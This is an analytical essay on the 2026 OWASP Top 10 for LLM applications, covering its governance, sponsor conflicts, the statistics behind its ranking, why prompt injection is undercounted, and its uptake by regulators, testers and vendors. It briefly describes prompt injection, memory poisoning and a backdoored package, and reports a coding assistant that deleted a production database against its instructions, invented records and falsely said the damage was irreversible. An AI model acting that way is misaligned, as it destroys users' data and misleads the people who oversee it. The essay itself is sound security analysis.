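The project makes most decisions without a formal vote. If a member makes a proposal and nobody objects for at least 72 hours, the project can treat it as agreed. Disputes go to the initiative's leader, then to the core team and finally to the board. The rules do not cover how to rank risks, so under them the leaders could choose different weights for the next edition.

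### Sponsors and conflicts of interest

The project began seeking sponsors in November 2024 because the OWASP Foundation could give it only limited resources. The first eleven included Palo Alto Networks, Snyk, HiddenLayer and Lakera, and OWASP's *Sponsors and Supporters* also names Trend Micro and ByteDance. Many sponsors sell products that protect AI systems.

According to OWASP's *Become A Sponsor*, sponsorship money pays for operations, outreach and research. In return, sponsors get their logo on every document the project produces, joint webinars and access to its media partners. OWASP says sponsorship does not affect governance, and its rules give sponsors no vote. But sponsors' employees can contribute like anybody else, and they have a commercial interest in the result. OWASP (2026) reported in March that larger companies had bought five former sponsors, including Lakera and Pangea,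 and took this as a sign of its frameworks' influence on the AI security market.

The 2017 dispute over the web list began in a similar situation, when critics suspected that a project leader's company would profit from a new entry. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement of the 2026 edition, Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury welcomed excessive agency's higher ranking and advised companies to start with that risk. Zenity sells protection against it and employs the list's co-lead. Nothing suggests that Lambros favoured the entry, and he and Wilson published the data behind their analysis, which makes a hidden preference easier to detect. The voters' interests are harder to check. About 29 ballots were cast, so five from one company would be 17% of the total, although using medians limits the effect of a few extreme scores.

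OWASP's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) deals with this situation only in general terms. Its opening summary tells everyone who takes part in OWASP to declare real or perceived conflicts and to step away from the decisions concerned. The detailed procedure applies only to directors, senior officers, employees and members of committees with board-delegated powers, and only to their financial interests in organisations that do business with OWASP. If the board finds a conflict, it looks for a better deal elsewhere.

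That procedure suits the choice of a supplier, but it helps little when a volunteer scores a risk that their employer sells protection against, because OWASP has no deal to compare. If everyone followed the summary strictly, Lambros and many of the most knowledgeable contributors might have to abstain from the ranking. Disclosure would be more practical. Lambros and Wilson already publish their incident labels, and a list of the voters' employers would show how many voters work for companies that sell protection against the risks they ranked.

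## Does the LLM ranking match what has gone wrong?

Votes from about 29 practitioners account for three quarters of the 2026 ranking, and they may have worried about the wrong risks. To check, Lambros and Wilson compared the vote with thousands of public records of AI-related flaws and harms, and found that the two rankings agree only weakly. The comparison has weaknesses, some of which they acknowledge and some of which they seem to have missed. Both lead the list they were checking, but they present the work as their own exploratory analysis, not as OWASP's position.

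### What the records contain

They started with 7,714 records and could sort 6,639 of them. All but 342 come from three vulnerability databases: CVE, GitHub's security advisories, and OSV, which covers open-source software. The other 342 come from AIAAIC, a collection of harms and controversies involving AI. A typical database record describes a software bug, while a typical AIAAIC record is a news summary about, say, a deepfake or a discriminatory algorithm.

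The OWASP GenAI Security Project describes the new edition as "grounded in thousands of real-world AI security incidents", but 95% of the records come from the vulnerability databases. Many readers will take "incidents" to mean attacks or accidents.

Other collections use the word just as loosely. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset of 7,725 records, includes any publicly disclosed vulnerability in AI software and any laboratory attack with a credible write-up. According to its documentation, it also has one entry for each type of attack that NVIDIA's testing tool garak can try. The two collections are nearly the same size, share several sources and number their records in the same way, so they may be related, but I have no proof.

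Lambros and Wilson found the vulnerability records by searching for AI-related keywords, which also return software that mentions machine learning but contains no language model. They report that 2,394 records, more than a third, fit none of the 20 candidate entries. They describe these as real AI harms, such as facial recognition that misidentifies people, but that can't be right for most of them. Only 342 records came from the harm collection, so at least 2,052 of the 2,394 must be vulnerability records.

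The same arithmetic casts doubt on their account of weaponised LLM abuse, a candidate the working group left off the list. They count 863 records for it and attribute the number to a broad definition that includes deepfakes and disinformation. But at least 521 of these records came from vulnerability databases, which do not collect deepfakes. Either the databases contain many records of other kinds of abuse, or the models that sorted the records misclassified many of them.

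### How accurate was the sorting?

Three language models, Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3, each read every record and assigned it one entry or "out of scope". A human then checked 323 of the labels to estimate precision, the share of records filed under an entry that belong there.

| Entry | Precision | Why the models went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 93% | They seldom did |
| Supply chain | 93% | They seldom did |
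| Cross-modal safety bypass | 44% | A deepfake can fit this entry and two others |
| Compositional fine-tuning alignment subversion | 33% | Unknown, because the human checked only one label |
| Hidden context exposure | 31% | Attackers often extract hidden instructions in order to write a better injection |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 13% | Poisoning and ordinary data faults look similar |

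The 323 checks average about 16 for each of the 20 entries. One entry had only one check, which leaves a plausible range of 3% to 78%. All 323 checks were on vulnerability records, so nobody measured how well the models sorted the AIAAIC records.

Lambros and Wilson also needed recall, the share of the true cases that the sorting finds. To measure it, one reviewer, the project's author, labelled 1,200 records as an answer key. The reviewer chose a label from the text alone, looked at the three models' votes and then made a final decision. The first choice differed from the models' consensus about 900 times, and the final choice differed 553 times. So in roughly 350 cases the reviewer dropped the first answer and adopted the models' answer. The models may have spotted things the reviewer missed, or the reviewer may have deferred to them too readily. A second reviewer could have helped to settle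 the question, and Lambros and Wilson name the lack of one as their main limitation.

Their two descriptions of the classifier are also hard to reconcile. In one, the three models vote and place 2,394 records out of scope. In the other, the classifier behind the ranking assigns every record to some entry, including the 38% of the answer key that belongs under none. If the second is right, the counts include thousands of irrelevant records. The authors say these especially inflated the counts for sensitive information disclosure, misinformation and cross-modal safety bypass.

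### Correcting the counts

If the size of the classifier's errors is known, it is possible to estimate the true number of cases from the number of records filed:

estimated cases = records filed × precision ÷ recall

In the invented example below, entries A and B have the lowest and highest precision the authors measured, with made-up recall. Entry C has the values they assumed for AIAAIC records when they had no measurements.

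| Invented example | Entry A | Entry B | Entry C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records filed | 100 | 60 | 10 |
| Precision | 13% | 93% | 50% |
| Records that belong | 13 | 56 | 5 |
| Recall | 50% | 80% | 1% |
| Estimated true cases | 26 | 70 | 500 |

A has the highest raw count and C the lowest, but the correction reverses the order. A's estimate falls because most of its records don't belong to it. C has only five genuine records, but its estimate rises because the calculation treats them as 1% of the total.

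Lambros and Wilson use a Bayesian version of this calculation, which turns a range of plausible values for precision and recall into a range of plausible ranks for each entry. An entry with poor or few measurements gets a wide range, which shows how little the data can establish.

At one point they write that entries with low precision get large upward corrections. Low precision alone pushes an estimate down, as entry A shows, and only low recall pushes it up. The mistake may be in the wording and not in the code, but it's confusing in a report for readers with no statistical training.

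The assumption behind entry C matters more. For 16 of the 20 entries, the authors could not measure recall on AIAAIC records and assumed it was about 1%. In the simple formula, each of these records counts as about 50 true cases, while a vulnerability record usually counts as one or two, so a few dozen news stories could count for more than thousands of software flaws. The authors call the assumption conservative. It widens the ranges, but it also raises any entry to which the models assigned AIAAIC records.

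### How well do the vote and the records agree?

The comparison uses Cohen's kappa, which measures how much the two rankings agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two inspectors each call 50 of the same 100 buildings unsafe. If they were guessing, they would agree on about 50 buildings. If they agree on 60, they have 10 more agreements than chance would produce, out of a possible 50 more, so kappa is 10 ÷ 50, or 0.20. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than guessing. The version used here gives less weight to small differences in rank than to large ones.

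Kappa between the vote and the records is about 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The interval includes both zero, which would mean the two rankings agree no better than chance, and values that researchers usually call moderate agreement, so the analysis neither confirms nor refutes the vote. The interval is wide partly because the comparison covers only 17 entries, leaving out the three that the blend ranks by vote alone.

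The table shows the five largest disagreements. Ranks are out of 20 candidates, with the plausible range in brackets.

| Risk | Rank by vote | Rank by records | Place on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) | 1 |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) | 7 |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) | Not listed |
| MCP tool interface exploitation | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) | Not listed |
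| Weaponised LLM abuse | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) | Not listed |

Lambros and Wilson think the public records haven't caught up with two new threats. One is persistent memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants something false in the notes that an agent keeps between sessions. The other involves the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to outside tools. Their explanation is plausible, since OWASP gives the same reason for filling some places on its web list from a survey.

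The table also shows how uncertain prompt injection's rank is in the incident data. OWASP has told readers that incidents alone would have left it off the list, and the trade press repeated this. But its twelfth place is the middle of a range from fourth to eighteenth, which includes several places well inside a top ten.

The two rankings agree best on sensitive information disclosure, which both put near the top, and on three minor candidates near the bottom. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells protection against excessive agency, said that judgment and record agreed most clearly on that risk. The analysis does not single out excessive agency in this way. Even the agreement on sensitive information disclosure calls for some caution, because it is one of three entries to which the classifier wrongly assigned many records.

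### Is the ranking robust?

Lambros and Wilson conclude that the expert ranking is robust because neither four "frontier" classifiers nor a check against the answer key changed it. How strongly this supports their conclusion depends on what they varied in those tests.

| Part of the ranking | What the tests changed |
|---|---|
| The model that sorts the records | Four alternatives |
| The method of combining vote and records | Two versions |
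| The vote | Random variation around the same 29 or so answers |
| The weights of 0.75 and 0.25 | Nothing |
| The sources of the records | Nothing |
| The 20 candidates and their definitions | Nothing |
| The reviewer who wrote the answer key | Nothing |

The main test compared the existing classifier with four other models on the same records, under rules fixed in advance. The measure was balanced accuracy, which gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. The existing classifier scored 0.863, and the other models scored between 0.691 and 0.744. The order of the entries by number of records, as the existing classifier sorted them, also closely matched the order in the answer key, with a correlation of 0.918 on a scale where 1 means identical.

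These results suggest that a different classifier would have produced much the same order of incidents. That order agrees only weakly with the experts' vote. Because the vote did not depend on the classifier, the stability of the incident ranking does not show that the expert ranking is robust.

The existing classifier's win was also easier than it sounds. Three of the four challengers were the same models that had already sorted the records. All four date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger models were available by August 2026. The answer key was also used to calibrate the existing classifier, although the paper describes the data for the final comparison as held out. The challengers did better at recognising records that belonged under no entry. One of them recognised about half of these, while the existing classifier recognised none.

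The classifier did worse on a smaller test with outside data, matching the labels that OWASP's group on agents had given its own incidents in only 12 of 46 cases (26%). The authors call this modest corroboration. With 20 entries to choose from, 12 matches are more than chance would give, but with 34 mismatches it is reasonable to doubt the labels on the other 6,639.

The paper acknowledges much of this, including that the person who reviewed the statistics also wrote the ranking, and it calls for an independent reviewer. The published answer key includes the reviewer's first and final labels, which made it possible to find the 350 labels the reviewer changed. Tracing a record back to its source is harder, because the published records have internal numbers instead of CVE identifiers and 497 of them have no text.

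More demanding tests could use the existing models. Someone could leave out the AIAAIC records, assume a recall of 10% instead of 1%, or raise the weight on incidents from a quarter to a half, and see which entries change places. A second panel of voters would be harder to arrange, but it would test the votes, which affect the ranking most.

### Ten ranks or three tiers?

The analysis itself produces three tiers rather than ten ranks. The top tier is prompt injection, which finished in the top three in 99% of the 16,000 recalculations, and sensitive information disclosure, which did so in 95%. The middle tier is excessive agency, supply chain, and data and model poisoning. Unbounded consumption heads the bottom tier and reached the top five in about a third of the runs. The other four entries, which the analysis leaves unordered, each reached the top five in fewer than 5% of runs.

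OWASP numbered all ten anyway. Lambros and Wilson call the difference one of presentation, but it matters more than that, because a manager who sees misinformation ranked seventh and improper output handling tenth will probably pay for work on misinformation first.

Numbers give people a short label for each risk, and some readers will see any order as a ranking anyway. But OWASP could give each entry a permanent code, list the entries alphabetically within three tiers, and explain that order to readers. Permanent codes would also keep labels such as LLM06 from changing meaning between editions.

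The tiers also call for some caution because the vote dominates the result. Prompt injection is almost certain to finish near the top, although the records put it twelfth. The paper acknowledges that a high probability usually reflects strong support among the voters. The tiers mostly summarize what 29 people think, with some allowance for uncertainty, so they don't show two independent sources reaching the same answer.

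### A hundred advisories read by hand

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) read a smaller set of records more carefully in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*. They collected 295 GitHub security advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 that mentioned LLM-related terms. An advisory describes a vulnerability in an open-source package, the versions it affects and any fix.

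The researchers looked up each of the 133 affected packages and removed those that had little to do with language models, which left 260 advisories. They drew 100 of these at random, and two of the researchers independently labelled each one with every entry that applied from the 2025 edition of OWASP's list. Their kappa was 0.76 before they discussed their differences, so two people with written guidelines can apply the list fairly consistently to this kind of record.

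| Entry | Advisories, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |
| System prompt leakage (now hidden context exposure) | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

The figures add up to more than 100 because 37 advisories received several labels. In one, an attacker's prompt influences the input to a tool on a tool server, and the software passes that input on to be run without checking it properly. The researchers filed it under prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency. A system that allows only one label per record would have to drop two of these labels.

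Supply chain comes first by a wide margin, partly because of where the data comes from. GitHub's advisories cover packages that other people build into their own software, so almost any flaw in one is a supply chain problem for someone else. The gap between excessive agency and prompt injection is too small to be meaningful in a sample of 100.

Shifat and colleagues also looked at the underlying programming mistakes and found no new types. Across all 295 advisories, the most common weaknesses were code injection, command injection and deserialization of untrusted data, in which a program unpacks data from an untrusted source without checking it. Cross-site scripting and SQL injection were also among the ten most common. The code around a language model therefore fails in the same ways as other code, and developers can look for many of these flaws with the tools they already have. However,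 the weakness types do not show how an attacker reaches a flaw, such as when an injected command comes from a model that has read a malicious web page.

The two studies disagree about nearly everything else.

| | Lambros and Wilson | Shifat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Records labelled | 6,639 | 100 |
| Sources | Three vulnerability databases and AIAAIC | GitHub advisories |
| Who chose the labels | Language models, with human checks on a sample | Two people, independently |
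| Labels per record | One | One or more |
| Software unrelated to LLMs | In the corpus, as a large share | Removed beforehand |
| Correction for errors | Statistical | None |
| Prompt injection | 12th of 20 | 3rd of 10 |
| Misinformation | 2nd of 20 | No cases |

Most of the differences follow from these choices. Single labels hide risks that usually occur together with others, and AIAAIC adds a kind of harm that never appears in software advisories. The larger study is much broader, but I trust the smaller one's labels more. Neither measures how often attackers succeed, because both mostly count reported flaws.

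A ranking based on known attacks would use far fewer cases. If known exploited flaws were as common in these vulnerability records as in MITRE's 2025 dataset, about 30 would remain for ranking 20 candidates.

### Why are there so few records of prompt injection?

The official list attributes prompt injection's low count to what its authors call a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes them as saying, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Lambros and Wilson give the same reason. Invicti makes the stronger claim that low counts mean the defences are working.

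Older flaws give a reason to doubt this. Cross-site scripting still tops MITRE's ranking of weaknesses in CVE records after more than twenty years of defences. When a flaw is famous, more researchers look for it and report what they find, and the extra reports can easily outweigh the effect of better defences.

Statements from people close to the list also fit the explanation poorly. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers were improving their injection techniques faster than models were learning to detect them. Two months before the list came out, OWASP's Ariel Fogel called injection an "unresolved problem" at a security conference (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). The list itself advises developers to assume that an injection will get through.

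The explanation could still hold if "defence" means limiting the damage. If an injection fools an email assistant that has no permission to send anything, for example, there is no exploit worth publishing. But limiting permissions is also the remedy for excessive agency, so it should have reduced the number of records for that risk too. Yet according to Invicti, both the vote and the records clearly place excessive agency near the top.

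Lambros, one of the paper's authors, offers a rival explanation in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026). People file a CVE when a particular version of a product has a particular flaw, but an injected model is working as its makers built it to, on untrusted text. There is often no version to name, no patch to ship and no vendor who agrees that anything is broken. On this account, the databases would undercount injection even if nobody defended against it.

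That explanation is more convincing, but it can't be complete, because 18 of the 100 advisories that Shifat and colleagues read did involve prompt injection. Ten of the 18 also involved improper output handling, and ten involved excessive agency. In such cases a vendor can patch the software around the model, so someone can file an advisory. Injections that affect only a conversation, such as when someone talks a chatbot into breaking its rules, probably leave no record.

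The overlap suggests that the rule of one label per record is another cause. If an attacker uses an injection to steal data, the models may file the record under sensitive information disclosure instead of prompt injection. High precision means that the records under prompt injection belong there, but it does not measure how many cases were filed elsewhere. There is a correction for missed cases, but it relies on an answer key that also allows only one label.

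Each explanation predicts something that somebody could check.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is true | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Defences stop most attacks | Many attempts and few successes, especially in well-defended applications | Companies' logs of blocked and successful injections, or tests with the defences switched on and off |
| Databases have no place for injection | Many confirmed injections without a CVE or advisory | A sample of findings from penetration tests and bug bounties, traced to the databases |
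| One label hides it | Injection as a step in records under other entries | A second reading that allows several labels |

The last check would take the least work, because the text of 6,142 records is public and two people could label a few hundred of them using Shifat and colleagues' method. The first would be the hardest, because companies seldom publish their attack logs. Until someone does these checks, the defence effect is close to untestable, because its supporters can read a low count as proof of good defences and could have read a high count as proof of danger.

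OWASP's own work on agents puts prompt injection much higher than twelfth. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) summarises a June report in which OWASP links injection to six of the ten risks on its separate list for agents. But that figure counts risk categories, not incidents, and several of the cases in the article are supply chain attacks. In one, attackers put a backdoor into LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use, and people downloaded it nearly 47,000 times in three hours.

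Every explanation for the low count implies a true position higher than twelfth, so first place is a defensible judgment. But that judgment is based on the voters' knowledge of how the attack works, not on the records.

### Is misinformation underrated?

Misinformation is the reverse case, ranking second in the records but thirteenth in the vote. According to the list, a wrong answer turns into a wrong action once a model's output drives other software, and this happens more often than the voters assumed. Invicti calls misinformation's rise to seventh place "probably still conservative" and gives the example of a coding assistant that reports a nonexistent flaw and wastes three hours of an engineer's time.

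According to Help Net Security, a Replit coding assistant deleted a company's production database in 2025 with no attacker involved, although its instructions were to change nothing. It also invented thousands of records and wrongly reported that nobody could undo the damage.

But Lambros and Wilson attribute the high count to a large volume of deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation in AIAAIC. Someone who makes a fake video of a politician usually gets the output they wanted. The video may mislead the public, but it doesn't show that an LLM application gave its user a wrong answer, which is what OWASP means by misinformation. So the official list uses the count as evidence about unreliable agents, even though its own leaders put it down largely to deliberate fakes.

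The misinformation count is unreliable. AIAAIC contributed only 342 records in all, so it can't have supplied many for any one risk. If misinformation is among the 16 entries with an assumed recall of 1%, a few AIAAIC records could account for most of its rank. The classifier also assigned too many records to misinformation, as it did to two other entries. Shifat and colleagues found no misinformation in their 100 advisories, which suggests that many of the vulnerability records labelled misinformation don't belong there.

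None of this shows that the voters were right. Vulnerability databases have no place for wrong answers or persuasive prompts, and companies rarely announce that they acted on a chatbot's mistake. Shifat and colleagues warn that their count of zero may reflect what people report rather than the absence of the risk. The databases miss the failures OWASP has in mind, while AIAAIC includes many that OWASP does not, so the true frequency could be higher or lower than the ranking implies.

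One person could start by reading the 342 AIAAIC records and sorting them into deliberate fakes, wrong answers that people believed and wrong answers that software acted on. If most were fakes, the case that the voters underrated misinformation would be weak. If many belonged to the other two groups, the voters' ranking would need an explanation. To measure frequency, researchers would need something like a register of automated actions that companies had to reverse because a model was wrong. Lambros and Wilson name misinformation as the entry most likely to move once better data exist.

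## Who requires or relies on the LLM list?

Companies already use the LLM Top 10 to test, buy and sell AI products, despite the weaknesses of its ranking. Public authorities have been slower to cite it. Many documents link the list to a law or an official standard, but most of them come from OWASP or vendors and are not binding. The list gains official force only when a body with authority cites it, and even then that body may only recommend it or give it as an example.

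### Public authorities

NIST's profile of generative AI risks, AI 600-1, does not include OWASP in its references, though NIST published it in July 2024, almost a year after the first LLM list. The profile describes prompt injection, data poisoning, leaks of personal data, false statements made confidently and untrustworthy third-party components, which together cover about half of OWASP's entries. For prompt injection, NIST links to a research paper, NVIDIA's developer blog and a researcher's demonstration of an attack on Bing Chat. For data poisoning, it links to the security company CrowdStrike.

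NIST's newer work on AI security could carry more weight, because it builds on SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that American federal agencies must apply. An overlay adapts that catalogue to one kind of system. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, was renamed in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The page names three documents that the overlays will draw on, all NIST's own.

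In a January outline, NIST (2026) explained how it builds an overlay. Its staff match each attack in NIST's own taxonomy of attacks on AI to controls in the catalogue, identify which controls an agency should already have, and then tailor the controls to the use in question. Each control carries the code of the attack it addresses. A tester who works with the LLM list would file a failure of least privilege, the control that limits what users, services and models can reach, under excessive agency (LLM03), but NIST's template has a field only for its own attack code. The outline covers predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants. NIST has planned a separate overlay for generative AI and intends to finish the series in 2027, if it has the resources.

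Australia has gone further. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, publishes an Information Security Manual for government bodies and their suppliers. In September 2024, thirteen months after the first edition of OWASP's LLM Top 10, the directorate added a control, ISM-1923, that calls for developers of LLM applications to mitigate the risks in the list. The manual already had a similar control for the Web Top 10. Organisations apply the manual according to their own risks, and it is not itself a law, so an agency can depart from a control if it can justify doing so. ISM-1923 doesn't specify an edition of the list, so its coverage changed when OWASP's volunteers widened several entries in August 2026.

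Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires cybersecurity for systems the law classes as high-risk. The article lists the main attacks, including poisoned training data, poisoned model components and inputs that cause a model to make mistakes, but does not mention OWASP.

Technical standards will supply the detail, and a different OWASP project, the AI Exchange, is involved in them. Its *AI Security Overview* says the project has contributed substantially to international ISO/IEC standards and to those for the AI Act. The Exchange provides guidance on AI security, not a ranked list. If the European standards end up resembling OWASP's advice, that will show the Exchange's influence and will not give the Top 10 any legal standing.

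### The nine-framework appendix

In the 2025 edition of the list, OWASP linked each entry to outside frameworks. For 2026 it replaced these links with a single appendix that connects all ten risks to nine frameworks and states the version of each, so that the references stay correct when a framework changes. Invicti considers this the most immediately useful structural change in the document for people fitting AI risk into an existing compliance programme.

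| Framework | Publisher | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | MITRE | Techniques for attacking AI systems |
| ATT&CK | MITRE | Techniques for attacking computer systems in general |
| CWE | MITRE | Types of software weakness |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Voluntary guidance on managing AI risk |
| AI 600-1 | NIST | Risks of generative AI, with suggested actions |
| AI Controls Matrix | Cloud Security Alliance | Security controls for AI services |
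| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP | Ranked risks of agents |
| GenAI Data Security | OWASP | Data security risks of generative AI |
| AI Vulnerability Scoring System | OWASP | A method for scoring severity |

The nine publications carry less official weight than their number suggests. Three are OWASP's own. MITRE's three are catalogues that help a tester describe an attack or a mistake, and they set no requirements for a company to meet. NIST's two are voluntary. The last is a matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It comes closest to something an auditor could check a company against, because it consists of controls.

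Four weeks later, OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) linked 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to related controls in 25 frameworks, some of which carry more serious consequences. According to a copy of the software package's documentation on PkgStats, the 25 frameworks include the EU AI Act, PCI DSS, SOC 2 (a type of audit report on a service company's controls), FedRAMP (the American government's approval programme for cloud services) and DORA (the EU's rules on the digital resilience of banks and insurers).

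The documentation has a coverage matrix of twenty frameworks against three OWASP lists, and all sixty cells are ticked. The twenty include two standards for industrial control systems, which run facilities such as factories and power plants. Prompt injection presumably has some link to factory security, but a matrix with no blanks doesn't help a manager decide which frameworks fit well. Any useful distinctions must be in the individual mapping files. The LLM list has 23 of these, which follow its 2025 edition.

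### How a test becomes evidence

A mapping lets a company use work done under one document to meet a requirement in another. Suppose a company runs a customer service chatbot and has promised a large client that it follows NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Under Measure 2.7 of the framework, organisations should evaluate and document the security and resilience of their AI systems.

1. The company's security team sends the chatbot 200 injection attempts. Six succeed, and the test tool files the result under LLM01.
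2. A compliance officer looks up LLM01 in a mapping, finds Measure 2.7 beside it, and files the report there.
3. The client's auditor opens the file for Measure 2.7, finds a dated test report and accepts that the company has evaluated its system's security.

Everyone involved acted honestly, and the company learned something about its chatbot. But Measure 2.7 covers the whole system, including outages and stolen passwords, and the test covered only one kind of attack. The file would look much the same if 60 attempts had succeeded, because the item requires an evaluation, not a particular score. The file also contains nothing about OWASP's main advice on injection, which is to limit what a manipulated model can do. The list's ranking didn't affect the file either, because testing for the tenth entry would have satisfied the item just as well as testing for the first.

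The person who wrote the mapping meant only that the OWASP entry and the NIST item are related. The auditor later treats addressing the entry as proof of meeting the item, although nobody at NIST or OWASP decided that this was enough.

Mappings are still useful. A company subject to four frameworks can run a test once and use the result for all four, which leaves its team more time to fix the chatbot. *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a guide from CyberSaint, which sells risk management software, argues well that general frameworks also need more specific guidance to fill them in. NIST's framework, the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, all call for organisations to identify and treat AI risks but leave many of those risks unnamed, and the OWASP list names specific ones.

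CyberSaint then overstates its case by promising that organisations which assess their systems against OWASP's two AI lists will produce most of the evidence for all three frameworks as a byproduct. An organisation that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also has to show, among other things, who is responsible for AI, how it trains its staff and how it audits itself. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover record-keeping and human oversight. A team could test for all ten LLM risks every week and still have little evidence on any of these points.

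### Test tools and scorecards

Testers have adopted the list more readily than anyone else. ai-blackteam, a small tool with 1,020 prepared attacks, produces a scorecard for the LLM Top 10 when a user changes its "standard" setting to "llm". LatticeFlow, an AI evaluation company, has turned the 2025 edition into a framework of ten risks and forty controls, with tests that mark a control as passed or failed. It refined the controls by looking at what vendors do in practice, to keep them enforceable. Its customers are therefore assessed on OWASP's risks, but LatticeFlow decides what is sufficient to address them.

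The codes have also entered software design. AWS's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, a compliance page in a sample project from Amazon's cloud business, tells developers to give each LLM security risk exactly one main code from LLM01 to LLM10 and to note any others in a separate field. This is convenient for a database, but Shifat and colleagues found that 37 of the 100 advisories they read by hand needed more than one code.

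In OWASP's March 2026 announcement, Fujitsu, a sponsor of the GenAI Security Project, says it uses OWASP's mappings to build its own vulnerability scanner for language models.

Most of these tools follow the 2025 edition, and some guides use even older ones. CrowdStrike still explained version 1.1 of the list, from 2023, after the 2026 edition had come out. Outdated editions can mislead buyers, because a good result for LLM10 on a 2025 scorecard concerns computing costs, not improper output handling, which the code now stands for. Guides to the new edition can also contain errors. CyberSaint says that four entries moved by three or more places, but only three did.

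### Sales claims and purchasing

Vendors were also quick to use the new edition to market their products. Eleven days after its release, Meiri (2026) presented its entries alongside Akamai's firewall for AI in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*. The security company Palo Alto Networks, another of the project's sponsors, offers a paper titled *Complying with OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications and NIST AI 600-1*. A company can't comply with either the OWASP list or the NIST profile in the usual sense, since the profile consists of suggestions and the list consists of explanations and advice.

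People are starting to use the word "standard" for OWASP's AI work, as they did for the web list. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's September announcement, the managing director of PromptArmor, a security vendor, thanked OWASP for resources that "set the industry standard for secure AI". CyberSaint calls the two AI lists security standards in its opening sentence and says a few lines later that neither is a compliance framework.

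OWASP has encouraged this market more than it did for web applications. It tells makers of web security tools that nobody can truthfully claim to cover the whole Web Top 10. For LLM applications, it publishes the *Solutions Reference Guide* (2025), which matches the listed risks with open-source and commercial products, and it expanded its online directory of AI security products in 2026. OWASP describes the guide as vendor-agnostic, and listing a product beside a risk does not mean that the product removes the risk. A hurried buyer could easily assume that it does, though, and a salesperson has an incentive not to correct them.

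Evidence about purchasing is thinner. Respan reports that buyers cite OWASP's documents in procurement questionnaires, and CyberSaint says that assessments of AI vendors increasingly use the list's codes. Both companies gain from the trend they describe, and neither gives figures. The clearest document is Aona AI's template, *OWASP LLM Top 10 Security Checklist*, which covers all ten risks of the 2025 edition and states what evidence to ask for under each. Aona AI tags each item "Build", "Buy" or "Both", so a purchasing team can pick out the questions meant for suppliers. The template shows that Aona AI expects buyers to ask these questions, but not how many do.

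A survey of companies with a known sample could settle how widely buyers and developers use the list, but OWASP cites none in its announcement. Its counts of downloads and LinkedIn members measure only interest, since someone may download the list to improve an application or just to update marketing material. A useful survey would ask which edition a company uses and whether it has ever delayed a product or rejected a supplier because of a finding in one of the list's ten categories.

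### Certificates

OWASP does not certify vendors, testers or software, and it advises caution about anyone else's trust marks, according to *Assessment and Certification* in its draft standard for verifying LLM applications. Other organisations may offer assessments as long as they don't present them as OWASP's.

One private scheme has a closer link to an OWASP list, but it is the list for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, launched AIUC-1, a certification for AI products, in 2025. Outside auditors assess each product every year, and the startup repeats the technical tests every quarter. OWASP has published a two-way mapping between AIUC-1's requirements and the ten agentic risks. It also lists eight areas where the scheme may need new or stronger requirements, particularly on agent identity and on containing agents while they run.

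This mapping is more useful than one that lists only matches, because it also records what is missing. If AIUC-1's owners act on the gaps, companies seeking the certificate will have to meet requirements drawn from an OWASP list. Buyers of AI products increasingly want to know what an agent can do with their data and systems, so the agentic list may be incorporated into certification requirements before the LLM list is.

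### Pace compared with the web list

In July 2005, when the web list was about two and a half years old, MasterCard told the companies that scanned merchants' websites to test for all ten flaws on it. The LLM list reached the same age in early 2026.

| Route to force | Web list by mid-2005 | LLM list by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | An FTC official endorsed it, and OWASP named 26 users | 10,000 downloads in 48 hours and 30,000 LinkedIn members |
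| Purchasing | Endorsers urged customers to hold vendors to it | Checklists for buyers, and vendors' reports of questionnaires |
| Tests and audits | MasterCard ordered scans for all ten flaws | Test tools with scorecards, chosen freely by their users |
| Official rules | The card industry built requirement 6.5 on it | An Australian control, and OWASP's own mappings to other rules |

Apart from attention, which commits a reader to nothing, use of the list is most advanced in testing. Anyone can inspect the tools and see the list's categories in them, whereas the evidence of its use in purchasing comes largely from sellers. Official use is the least advanced. Australia's control is an exception, but it applies mainly to government work in one country. MasterCard tied the web list to something that almost every online shop needs, and nobody has done the same for the LLM list.

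The LLM list also has more competition than the Web Top 10 had. In 2005 the card industry had few short, free texts to cite. A regulator who wants to name attacks on AI today can use NIST's taxonomy, MITRE's ATLAS, the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix or the AI Exchange. The Australian case suggests that the LLM list has the best chance of being cited in rulebooks that already cite the Web Top 10, whose writers can add a matching line for language models.

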